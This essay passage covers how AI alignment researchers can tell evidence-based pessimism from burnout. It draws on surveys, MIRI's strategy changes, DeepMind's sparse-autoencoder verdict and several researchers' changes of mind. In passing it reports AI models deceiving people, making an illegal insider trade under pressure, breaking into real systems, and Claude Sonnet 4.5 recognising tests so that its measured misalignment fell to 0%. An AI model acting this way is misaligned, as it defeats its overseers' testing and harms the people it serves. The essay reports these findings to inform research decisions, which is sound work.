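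In a newer poll, from February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk questioned people who were due to attend. The 59 who let the organizers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Respondents could also name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% named technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen, well behind advocacy and policy.

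People with opposite beliefs about alignment research could have voted this way, so the result doesn't necessarily show a lack of confidence in it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved would put new money into policy, and so would someone who thinks it can't be solved in time or that the field already has enough people. An attendee also complained that the organizers had invited people who largely shared their outlook, then given them memos that argued for some of the winning priorities. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

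### How people in these fields say they are coping

For a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on AI, other existential risks, factory farming and building the effective altruism community. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent picked six items from a list of psychological challenges.

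| Challenge | Share who reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Trouble leaving work behind at the end of the day | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety about work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 52% said these challenges harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

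Burnout was twice as common as hopelessness, so roughly half or more of the respondents who reported burnout did not report hopelessness. Burnout therefore often seems to occur without hopelessness, and a colleague who knows only that a pessimist is burned out should be slow to blame the pessimism on burnout. The survey supports only limited conclusions, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as burnout. Greenberg notes that the word can cover anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. Hopelessness is also not the same as believing that one's work makes no difference.

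With 80 respondents, the 59% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction from chance alone. Who chose to answer is a larger source of uncertainty. If burned-out people were twice as likely as others to respond to a survey about psychological strain, the true rate would be about 42%. If they were half as likely, because they were too tired to fill out another form, it would be about 74%.

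Some readers wondered whether fear of the end of the world had much to do with these figures. One compared them with surveys of young academics, who also work long hours and compete for status and jobs. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis covering 15,626 doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%. The questions differ from Greenberg's, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't make AI safety look exceptional.

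Another reader objected that academia is notorious for low pay and scarce jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in a well-funded field suffer as much as postdocs, the subject may be adding to the strain. The first reader answered that much AI safety work is insecure too, with many people moving between fellowships and grants that last a few months. More than a fifth of 647 alumni of AI safety and governance fellowships had done more than one.

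This dispute affects what a researcher can learn from her own burnout. Postdocs burn out even in sciences that are making rapid progress. If insecure jobs and long hours cause most of the burnout in alignment too, people will burn out about as often on viable agendas as on dead ones, and burnout will be almost no evidence of whether an agenda is viable. If the main cause is years of work that leads nowhere, as in Salamon's model, burnout will be better evidence.

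None of these surveys tracks exhaustion and beliefs about progress in the same people over time. A single survey that found tired researchers to be more pessimistic would reveal little about the cause, because tiredness may lower their estimates, low estimates may tire them, or a failing agenda may do both. It would be more useful to ask the same researchers every few months how exhausted they are, how likely they think their agenda is to succeed, and what results they have had since they were last asked. If one team member became exhausted and her estimate then fell, although she had no new results and her colleagues' estimates did not change, that would be fairly good evidence of demoralization.

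### MIRI changes course twice

Without such data, the best available accounts come from people who have publicly explained why they changed their minds. MIRI did so in 2020 and again at the start of 2024.

The earlier change concerned a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI wanted to resolve enough basic confusion about alignment and intelligence for people to think clearly about the risks before AI became dangerous, which it described in 2018 as "difficult, but possible". In particular, it hoped to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than the usual kind, which a computer produces by making many small adjustments to a neural network. By the end of 2019, MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

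A year later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also said that the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive, and that it was better to give it up and try something with a real chance. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than MIRI had expected.

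Soares's argument has the form of the stopping rule with a deadline, and he could make it without knowing why the programme had failed. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue it, for example by looking for mistakes in their approach. Finding one might have changed his conclusion.

Outsiders can't say whether the estimate behind the decision was sound, because MIRI kept most of this research confidential. For five older, public areas of research, MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) compares yearly forecasts of progress with MIRI's own ratings of the progress it made. Of the fifteen ratings for 2015 to 2017, eight matched the forecast, four were above it and three were below it. MIRI was grading its own work, but readers can see where it was surprised. The forecasts left out research that MIRI did not expect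 to publish soon, which would have excluded most of the work it later gave up on.

MIRI did not give exhaustion as a reason for leaving the 2017 programme, and said its work environment had improved. During the pandemic many of its researchers had moved into shared houses in quieter areas, where they found that research went faster, feedback came sooner and they changed direction more readily. Leaving the programme was the biggest of these changes of direction. MIRI wasn't short of money either, and held no formal fundraiser that winter. Living together could have made the researchers' opinions less independent, but nothing MIRI published shows whether it did.

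A failed programme can still have been a good bet. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (2025), an employee speaking personally called an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" and said it had produced essentially nothing.

MIRI made the second change, to policy and communications, after two surprises. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, so there seemed to be less time for research. Policymakers and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

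In an autumn 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The organization's pessimism about alignment therefore depended on a belief that the field could not do enough in about a decade. One critic thought it might, because conceptual progress tends to come suddenly. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, and their field may have looked stuck until Einstein showed that they could do without it. If alignment needs a similar conceptual change, years of slow progress are weaker evidence for pessimism than MIRI thought. But a critic could make the same argument about any stuck field, including one that never has a breakthrough.

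Not everyone at MIRI agreed, and the announcement includes a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who thought research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and wanted more of it to support regulation. Her dissent doesn't rule out social pressure, but an organization that wanted to hide disagreement would not have printed it. MIRI also took a financial risk. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) did not know how many of the past funders of its alignment research would pay for policy work, although it thought the new strategy might be easier to fund.

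Readers of the announcement asked what would happen to MIRI's credibility if alignment research started to go well. Someone at MIRI replied that people should then trust MIRI less on other subjects too, and that they themselves would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. The strategy clearly depends on that premise. It is less clear what MIRI would accept as progress, since it thinks most of the field works on the wrong problems.

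### How DeepMind's team reached its verdict on sparse autoencoders

The March 2025 decision by Google DeepMind's interpretability team concerned one tool, autoencoders, and the team had chosen its test before it knew the result. Smith and colleagues looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and was one where they thought autoencoders had an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests. They reasoned that a detector using only a few understandable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

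After the linear probe outperformed the autoencoders, the team checked whether it had tested the autoencoders fairly. The originals had been trained on ordinary text, so the team trained new ones on conversations, tried several ways of adapting the old ones, and even added prompts from the test task to the training data. No version matched the probe. The team also noted that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because it had used them to find and remove accidental patterns in the data. If those patterns had remained, the probe might have learned them and done worse.

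Their conclusion rested on more than this one test. By then several groups had looked for convincing cases where autoencoders beat simpler methods, and had found few. If autoencoders were a big step forward, such cases should have been easier to find. This argument treats a lack of successes as evidence, much as the breakthrough model does, and the evidence is stronger because so many people had been trying.

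Those other results were not fully independent, however, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The two results may therefore share some assumptions about what makes a fair test. Other teams had reported failures on different tasks, such as making a model forget something or steering its behaviour. The later experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features.

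The verdict is more credible because the researchers had hoped the method would work. The DeepMind team, like much of its field, had put a lot of energy into it, so both that investment and their reputations gave them reasons to continue. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* admits that the team behind the parallel study "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results fooled that team several times, and each time the advantage vanished when they built a stronger method for comparison. Both teams found their results discouraging, but the discouragement came after the results, which readers can check for themselves.

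The judgment was also modest. A claim about one tool is far easier to test decisively than MIRI's claim about a whole field.

### Garriga-Alonso leaves because things are going well

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and at FAR.AI, another AI safety organization, quit his job in December 2025. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, because he thought current strategies would be enough.

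In his essay from around that time, Garriga-Alonso compares his expectations with what he saw. There was surprisingly little cheating in training, and each new release seemed to reduce it further. He also cites an experiment in which a model, playing a trader under pressure, made an illegal trade on inside information. The model almost never did this when the instructions clearly discouraged it, and nearly always did when they encouraged it. He takes this to show that the model was trying to do what its managers wanted. The result supports his claim that models follow their developers' intentions, though it is less reassuring if those intentions are bad.

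Another result came more easily than Garriga-Alonso expected. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained simple detectors to recognize when a model was lying, then rewarded the model for answers that the detectors classified as honest. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso had expected more trouble with the model learning to fool the detectors instead.

In his exchange with Hubinger, he listed several claims that his view depends on and wrote that it would be bad news if any of them were wrong. Two of these are that each generation of models will make the next one easier to align, and that values won't drift far from one generation to the next. He also publicly debated Simon Lermen in *Will we get alignment by default with Adrià Garriga-Alonso*. Lermen had criticized the essay at length and thinks that people may get only one chance to align a superintelligence. After Garriga-Alonso quit, reports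 came out of Claude models breaking into real systems. These are the kind of warning sign he told people to watch for, but they do not directly test either of his claims about successive generations of models.

He told Hubinger that if everyone in alignment quit at once, "we'd be in terrible shape", but that the people already doing the work at Anthropic were enough and the rest should do something else. His reason for leaving was a judgment about how much one more person adds, which would be wrong if too many people acted on it or if the people he was counting on also left.

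He still has some interest in alignment. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his mentor profile at the training programme MATS, he calls it basically solved for current models but still sees a risk from future ones, and wants researchers to forecast what those will be like. He is also interested in technology that helps people and AI systems cooperate, because he now worries more about conflict between people.

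Garriga-Alonso gives no sign that exhaustion or pressure affected his decision. He does remark that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because their jobs and sense of importance depend on it. This is a fair warning to pessimists who are paid to work on alignment. But people who want to stop working on a problem have the opposite incentive, to conclude that somebody has solved it.

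### Dalrymple lowers his estimate and wants more work

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody made further progress on alignment. He was then a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public body that funds ambitious research.

David Dalrymple (davidad) had changed his mind about AI risk before. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with Vals, he recalls that AI risk did not worry him around 2012 because he thought very intelligent minds would tend towards good values. MIRI's founders had started from a similar belief in 2000, and Yudkowsky had rejected it by about 2003. Dalrymple gave it up after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players and showed him that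 a machine could be a brilliant strategist without any wisdom. He later mostly returned to his earlier view because of language models.

In *Dialogue*, Davidad explains his latest change almost as a likelihood ratio. He thinks that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, models went from imitating human values to grasping what it means to be good. He considers this "vastly more likely" under his old belief than under the one he had held since 2016. Moving from the middle of his earlier range to the middle of the new one takes a likelihood ratio of about 12, roughly what six independent tests would provide if each had the ratio of 1.5 from the first section's example.

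Other people cannot easily check whether his observations were worth that much. He does not think existing benchmarks measure this kind of goodness well. He says his confidence returned through talking to the models, and that a person with over a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He admits that this ought to make some people suspicious and would have made him suspicious in 2024.

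Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the dialogue, said that models still regularly lied to him and that their answers about right and wrong depended heavily on how he asked. He also argued that anyone who spends a long time with a source of ideas comes to think in its terms, whether or not the source is reliable. Davidad agreed that models often deceive people and are not yet reliably good. He tests his impressions by comparing the answers of different models, or of one model under different instructions.

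Alfour's objection is strongest where a good model and a merely agreeable one would behave alike. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so a long conversation with either kind might reassure someone. The conversation would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it would be little evidence of which kind the model is. Comparing models helps only if the two kinds would behave differently in the comparison. This is a social influence problem much like those in the last section, except that the influence may come from the model being assessed.

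Dalrymple's optimism depends heavily on how models are trained, which other people can observe. Today's models read most of human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He would still expect a system that learned only by trial and error to be a ruthless optimizer, so if developers moved towards that kind of training, he should by his own reasoning raise his estimate of the risk.

His lower estimate did not lead him to make the same decision as Garriga-Alonso. In the dialogue by Vals and davidad, he calls a risk of 5–8% unacceptable and says it deserves more effort. What matters for optimists and pessimists alike is how much difference more work would make. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try.

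Dalrymple did, however, become less hopeful about coordination. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a later interview by The Cognitive Revolution, his earlier research plan had assumed that the world would coordinate to use AI safely, and he now thinks that this won't happen. He hopes instead that many well-aligned AI systems will form an alliance against rogue ones. MIRI had moved in the opposite direction, losing hope in alignment and gaining some in coordination. The interview's introduction mentions that Dalrymple had by then left his post as programme director.

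### Reasons that people give in public

None of these people said they changed course because they were worn out. Yet in Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological challenges. The people in these cases may have been different from the respondents, but there is also good reason to expect public explanations to emphasize evidence and understate how much exhaustion contributed to the decision.

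Researchers who quit because of an argument are more likely to publish their reasons than those who quit because they are tired. Suppose 100 researchers quit, 40 because of evidence about their agenda and 60 because of exhaustion. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second explain themselves publicly, there will be 20 statements about evidence and three about exhaustion. A reader would conclude that evidence drives 87% of departures, when the true figure is 40%.

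Many people also have several reasons and choose which to mention, so the published reasons can be unrepresentative even if everyone is honest. People may leave out exhaustion because it is private and could worry the next employer or funder, while an argument about AI may interest strangers and help colleagues decide what to work on. Organizations also choose which reasons to give, since a strategy update has to make sense to donors and usually passes through several people before it is published.

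Some researchers may not know their own reasons. A tired researcher who has gone looking for a flaw in her agenda will sincerely report the one she finds. Optimists can also mislead themselves, for example when they want to move to another cause and notice that alignment is going better than they feared.

Changes of mind are also more newsworthy than steady opinions. People who talked to the same models as Dalrymple and kept their old estimates had little to announce, so public cases make the evidence look more persuasive than it was, on average, to the people who saw it.

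An argument can be right whatever led someone to it, so none of this is a reason to dismiss what these people wrote. It does mean that their statements are better evidence about alignment than about why researchers leave. Anyone could rerun the DeepMind team's test, but no one outside MIRI can check its confidential research or how its staff felt in 2020. Organizations could learn more about departures by surveying people anonymously about their reasons when they leave and again a year later, after they have rested and found other work. If many who had first blamed the agenda later said they had been exhausted, their former colleagues would have a reason to reexamine it.

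## Tests a researcher can run on their own judgment

A researcher who has come to believe her work is futile can test, while still in her job, whether evidence or exhaustion persuaded her. She can look for observations that she would expect under one explanation and not the other. Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for such tests among alignment researchers, and their support comes mostly from research on holidays, depression and business decisions, so she should treat each result as a hint.

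### Judging again after a rest

A demoralized researcher may have been low for a year and no longer remember seeing her agenda any other way, so she needs an earlier written estimate to compare with her current view. In June 2026 Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, described a day when the world seemed small and left a bad taste. Two days earlier it had seemed quite different. The world rarely changes much in two days, so she concluded that she had changed, though she found this easier to know than to believe. She added that it is harder to feel sure that things were good two months ago than two days ago.

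If a researcher's pessimism follows the evidence, a rest should hardly change her estimate of an agenda's chances, because the agenda will be the same when she gets back. If exhaustion is behind it, the estimate should rise. The meta-analysis *Do we recover from vacation?* found that holidays improved health and well-being by 0.43 standard deviations, but most of the gain disappeared after people went back to work. *I Need a Vacation* (Grant, Buchanan and Shockley, 2025) pooled more studies and found that the benefit fades more slowly. UNC Charlotte's *Ryan Grant explains how vacation time impacts employee well-being* (2026) puts its average length at 43 days. But these studies measured how people felt, which can improve without changing their opinion of a research agenda.

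A researcher could make her first estimate two weeks before a trip, because the last few days before leaving can be unusually stressful. Thomsen, Syrek and colleagues (2026) timed their first measurements this way for the same reason in *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination*. She could estimate again in her first week back, and once more about two months later. If her estimate rises and then falls again without any new results, it is probably following her mood.

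An unchanged estimate is harder to interpret, because she may not have rested. If she spent a month off going over her failed experiments, she hasn't really done the test. Thomsen and colleagues studied 190 workers who brooded a lot about their jobs. Two weeks after the holiday, the control group brooded only 7% less than before it, compared with 22% less among people whose phones had prompted them to keep up relaxing activities. The post *navigating burnout* suggests judging recovery by whether ordinary tasks feel easier than before. If answering an email is still a struggle, her estimate may be low for the same reason as before the break. In *You're not burning out because you're tired*, Torges warns that people who treat burnout as a lack of rest recover just enough to return to the situation that drained them.

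### Looking at things that have nothing to do with the agenda

A researcher can test her pessimism about an agenda by checking whether she has also become more pessimistic about unrelated projects, such as a friend's half-finished novel. If her pessimism is specific and well founded, her opinion of those projects should be about the same as before, but if she is demoralized, they will probably look worse too. The forecasting studies of depression support this test, since the pessimism in those studies extended to everyday events.

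A researcher who tests whether her pessimism extends beyond her own agenda has to choose the comparisons carefully. If she expects AI to cause a catastrophe within ten years, she has a reason to be pessimistic about her pension, and related agendas may share a flaw she has found in her own. It is better for her to predict things she can soon check, such as whether a colleague in another science will get his paper accepted or whether she will enjoy dinner on Friday.

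A researcher who answers cheerfully about dinner could still be burned out, because the WHO defines burnout in terms of work. She also needs comparisons from work. *navigating burnout* describes a mentor who kept a stock of small mathematical problems, never meant for publication, to give to students whose theses were getting them down. If a problem like that still delights her, she hasn't lost her appetite for research in general, and something about the agenda is more likely to be at fault. In *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*, Salamon notes that people who have run out of willpower can more easily see what still motivates them, since they can do little else. That is useful for choosing the next project, but a small puzzle is fun partly because nothing depends on it, so even a viable agenda may feel much heavier by comparison.

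### Writing down the argument, and what would reverse it

Justified pessimism depends on evidence, so a researcher who holds it should be able to say what would change her mind. She can start by writing a page of reasons for her pessimism that a stranger could check. She can include "The method failed on four of five models, and a simple baseline worked on all of them" but leave out "We have been fooling ourselves" unless she can say how. Then she can name a result that would raise her estimate of the chance of success, and roughly by how much. If she can't think of one, or if every result seems insufficient as soon as she thinks of it, then either she is demoralized or her theory rules out any good news in advance.

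This test favours people who argue well, including tired people who set out to find a flaw. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that an approach is going nowhere before she can explain why.

Even a good argument may support a smaller conclusion than the one its author draws. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky describes trying to write up the first recommendations of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded in 2007. He calls this a wicked problem, meaning a vaguely defined one with no clear goal and no way to tell when or whether you have reached it. Everything he wrote claimed either more than he could show or too little for anyone to care about. After weeks of this he decided the work was garbage, reasoning that experts had already read the same papers, donors would go on choosing charities with nice pictures, and nobody would visit the site.

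A GiveWell co-founder who had despaired of the project later wrote that the website they published was "actually pretty bad". When GiveWell began to move large amounts of money a few years later, it recommended none of the same charities. He had been fairly accurate about the product but wrong about whether to continue. An alignment researcher who lists good reasons why her current paper is worthless should check whether they also apply to the next one. This example may be unrepresentative, because people whose projects really were worthless seldom write essays about them fifteen years later.

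### Comparing dated predictions with results

A researcher can also, before running each experiment, write down how likely she thinks it is to succeed. If she is demoralized, her results should tend to beat her forecasts. Suppose she gives each of ten experiments a 20% chance and five of them work. If 20% were right and the experiments were independent, five or more would work only about 3% of the time, so she was probably too gloomy. If two work, her forecasts were about right.

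Forecasts of experiments are easier to score than forecasts of an agenda, but less important. Ten successes on a poor stand-in for the real problem don't make the agenda viable. A demoralized researcher may also prepare her experiments badly and so cause the failures she predicted. She could check for this by having a colleague run a few of the experiments.

Missed deadlines are weaker evidence against a project than they feel. While writing up GiveWell's recommendations, Karnofsky decided to look through 48 charities' websites. He got through six in the first hour and expected to need eight hours in all. Two weeks later he was about a third of the way through. He gave himself one more week to finish and got to 60%. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky attributes that year's delays to having had no idea how much work was left, not to a lack of effort. When people can't tell how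 much work is left, most fall behind schedule whether or not the project is any good, so being late barely changes the odds that it is.

He recommends treating an early deadline as a "deadline to have a better deadline". When it arrives, the researcher gives a more specific estimate, for example that she has settled a third of her questions and the rest would take until September. If that is too long, she cuts the project down. He also advises basing the estimate on the pace so far, which helps optimists, who tend to assume that the next part will go faster.

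### Asking someone who doesn't know the verdict

A researcher can give a reviewer their results and plans but withhold their conclusion, so the reviewer can't simply agree with it. A reviewer who isn't exhausted should also be pessimistic if the researcher's pessimism is justified, and more hopeful if it comes from exhaustion.

The closest research concerns the opposite mistake, staying too long. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments with senior executives in which handing the decision about a failing product to someone new reduced commitment to it slightly more than any other method. A study that Dunegan co-wrote tested a similar idea in a working organization and found conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. A newcomer hasn't spent years on the project and has no earlier decision to defend. A newcomer would probably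 also be free of the researcher's fatigue, though these studies didn't test that.

Karnofsky found that other people also ask better questions. Someone who has fallen behind wonders what that implies about them, while a colleague is more likely to ask how long this kind of work usually takes.

It is hard for a researcher to hide her verdict from a reviewer, because if she is gloomy, her summary will be too. She could send the raw log instead, or have a collaborator write the summary. The choice of reviewer matters even more, because a reviewer from a rival school may give any agenda of this type a 5% chance of success, and one who trained with her may share her mistakes. Their answers would then be weak evidence about this agenda in particular. She can check for this by asking them about two or three similar agendas.

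### Trying something else for two weeks

A researcher can test their pessimism about an agenda by working briefly on a different one. If the original agenda is the problem, the change should bring back some hope and energy. If the researcher is demoralized, the new work should soon look pointless too. Direct evidence for this test is thin. The studies of goal reengagement didn't use people's reactions to a new goal to judge the old one.

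A researcher trying a new project learns more from her reaction to its first setback than from her early enthusiasm, since almost any project is attractive for two weeks, before it has had time to fail. If a broken experiment makes her want to fix it, when the same failure on the old agenda would have ruined her week, that difference is informative. She should also compare the new project with the first two weeks of the old one, ideally using notes from the time, because those weeks will look naive in memory. Even if the new project disappoints her, she will have learned about an alternative she needed to evaluate anyway.

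### Deciding in advance when to stop

Torges spent roughly two years in a job that kept getting a little better and then worse again. It never became good, but he never reached the point where leaving felt clearly right, until one morning he couldn't work at all. A stopping rule sets that point in advance by specifying a condition and a date, and the project ends if it hasn't met the condition by then.

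Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who wrote a book about quitting, calls such conditions "kill criteria". Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a short guide that draws on her book, gives the example of someone who will keep developing a product unless it fails to meet certain benchmarks within two months. In an interview with Coaching for Leaders, Duke advised people to choose the criteria before the emotions of the moment can sway them.

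According to Wharton's guide, poker players also stop when they are emotional, sick or tired. This rule works well in poker because the player can return to much the same game the next evening. But a researcher who ended her agenda because she was tired would be making the mistake she wants to avoid. She should take a break instead and decide about the agenda later.

Experiments show that rules of this kind can help under some conditions. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Three worked best: setting minimum targets and changing course if the project missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people on how they reached a decision, whatever its outcome.

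In the experiments with executives, it also mattered where the rule came from. Better information did little to reduce the executives' commitment, and so did rules they set for themselves when they launched the product. A predetermined rule worked much better, though no method removed the bias completely. This suggests that a researcher should ask a colleague or funder to set the target, or at least to hold her to it.

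Having to explain how you reached a decision seems to help only gradually. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek had students supervise an invented trainee through eight rounds of mostly bad reports. Some students expected to explain their decision process to a committee, which helped them give up on the trainee more in the later rounds. People who have to justify a decision want more information first, and the time they spend gathering it increases their commitment. Running "one more experiment before I decide" can increase a researcher's commitment in the same way.

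Like the experiments on sunk costs, all of these used projects that were going badly, so a rule that made people abandon every project would have scored very well. None of them shows that stopping rules help people stick with a good project that looks bad for a while. Setting a decision date could plausibly help, because someone who has agreed to decide on 1 June doesn't need to reconsider after every bad afternoon in March.

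### Why vague milestones defeat the rule

"I will stop unless we make progress on interpretability by December" is a weak rule, because by then there will be something to call progress. Colleagues in a mature field would object if a researcher stretched the word, but in a preparadigmatic field some will agree with her whatever she decides. A hopeful researcher can therefore always conclude that she has met the condition, and a demoralized one that she hasn't.

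Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this problem with sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that in the first six months after an influential early paper, it learned rather little about whether the method could do what it hoped. Researchers were reducing the error in the autoencoders' reconstructions of a model's internal activity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would allow people to do. A stopping rule based on this error would have kept the work going indefinitely.

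The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones. It considers a proxy task good if success would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal. For the task to serve as a stopping rule, failure must also lower their confidence. Exploratory projects get a fixed period, ideally two weeks, after which the researchers look for a proxy task to check their insights. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and then they should move on. The team also advises researchers to talk to someone outside the project when they reach the deadline.

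A precise target can still be the wrong one. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate was about 8%. A researcher who had planned to stop when the rate reached zero would have been too optimistic and stopped too early.

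Short deadlines also penalize work that needs time. The DeepMind team itself describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found an internal direction that seemed to correspond to it. If they had insisted on a proxy task from the start, the project might have made no progress. The team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has unusually good taste and early access to new models. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sees the whole approach as another step towards a field that doesn't even aim to solve misalignment. Wentworth could add that two-week tests will keep researchers like Bob and remove those like Alice.

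In the breakthrough model, if a viable agenda produces one breakthrough every five years on average, a rule that demands one within a year will end 82% of viable agendas. A better condition is one that viable agendas usually meet in the time allowed and dead ones usually don't. Suppose that 80% of viable agendas and 30% of dead ones would meet it. A researcher who thinks her agenda has a 40% chance of being viable would raise that estimate to 64% if it passed and lower it to 16% if it failed. With the stopping threshold of 25% from the earlier example, she would continue if it passed and stop if it failed.

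For conceptual work, where even this may be impossible, Karnofsky's idea suggests a weaker rule. By the first date, the researcher must be able to say what she is trying to prove, and by the second, which step is most likely to fail. If two dates in a row pass without her idea becoming more specific, she stops. She will sometimes give up a good idea this way, but she will avoid spending six years on one that stays vague.

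### A log at 40% and a gut feeling at 5%

Suppose a researcher has kept a log for two years. She began with 50% confidence that her agenda was viable, and expected a breakthrough every five years if it was. She has had none, so by the formula in the section on persistence, her confidence should now be 40%. Without looking at the log, she estimates 5%. She takes a month off and, before looking at the log again, estimates 25%.

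To go from 40% to 5%, she would need evidence about 13 times as probable if the agenda is dead as if it is viable, but to go from 40% to 25%, she would need a ratio of only 2. The ratio needed to justify her gut feeling therefore fell by a factor of about 6 in a month when she learned nothing new about the agenda, so most of the original gap was probably due to exhaustion or some other passing state. This inference fails if a rival group published an encouraging result while she was away.

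The holiday itself could have made her too hopeful. *I Need a Vacation* found that longer trips help more but that a steeper decline can follow, according to the University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting*. She also chose to go away when she felt worst, and would probably have felt somewhat better a month later anyway. If she is back at 5% after two months at work, with no new results, she shouldn't assume that 25% was her true opinion. She has learned that her gut feeling is unstable, and she should rely more on other evidence.

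Suppose instead that it stays at 25%. The remaining factor of 2 may come from knowledge that isn't in the log. Perhaps every good result needed a week of adjustment by hand, or the two people who know the method best have quietly stopped using it. She can look for this knowledge by asking which of the planned experiments she would bet against. Say each has a 60% chance of working based on the log, but 30% based on her gut feeling. If only two of the next eight work, that result is about seven times as probable under the 30% forecast as under the 60% forecast. If five work, that result is about six times as probable under the 60% forecast.

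The gap may also come from a bias that a month's rest didn't remove, such as a mood she shares with her colleagues or a habit of belittling a goal she half wants to abandon. If so, she will probably still rate other people's projects lower than an outsider does and have trouble saying what is wrong with her own. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, she should settle on about 33%.

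This assumes the log is accurate, but its estimate may be too high, because she chose both starting numbers when she was new and enthusiastic. If she had started at 30%, two years without a breakthrough would have lowered her estimate to 22%. If she had started at 50% but expected a breakthrough every two years, it would now be 27%. Either correction would remove almost the whole gap between the log and her rested gut feeling, which would mean the gut feeling was right.

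The log may also be lopsided, because people write up experiments that worked but often drop failing ones before recording them. If the log has ten successes and ten failures, and she abandoned ten other experiments halfway, her success rate is a third, not half. Some successes may also concern the wrong part of the problem. In an interview with Deloitte, Duke passes on a lesson from Astro Teller, who runs Google's experimental laboratory X. A team that wants to train a monkey to perform on a pedestal should train the monkey first. The team can obviously build a pedestal, so building it teaches them nothing and makes the project harder to give up. The researcher could mark each entry in her log as monkey or pedestal. If nearly all of the successes are about software, datasets and easier versions of the problem, 40% is too high.

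### When the tests disagree

The tests will often conflict. A researcher may feel better after a rest, but find that her reviewer is as gloomy as she was and that her forecasts were about right. Before trying to resolve the conflict, she should check whether resolving it would change what she does.

In the example from the section on persistence, the faster alternative agenda was the better choice with three years left, even for a researcher who gave her present agenda a 40% chance of being viable. She should therefore switch whether her estimate is 5%, 25% or 40%. With ten years left, she should stay only if her estimate is at least 29%, so the difference between 25% and 40% matters, but she also has time to investigate which is more accurate.

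The decision is difficult when time is short and the answer depends on her judgment. Suppose the alternative has only a 10% chance of being viable, and three years remain. She should stay if her estimate is above about 21%. Her exhausted estimate of 5% favors leaving, while her rested estimate and the log both favor staying. Based on the log's figures, the month off reduced her 18% chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points, and it may have kept her from moving to something with half that chance.

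Resting takes much less time than recovering from burnout can. *navigating burnout* reports that its author once did no substantive research for over a year after burning out, and knows someone who had to leave a whole area of research for good. Losing one of her three remaining years would lower this researcher's estimate by about five percentage points, so a month off is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a loss by at least 8 percentage points. For the rest of the time, Karnofsky advises jogging rather than sprinting, aiming to make a little progress on 95% of days instead of making up for lost weeks in one heroic effort.

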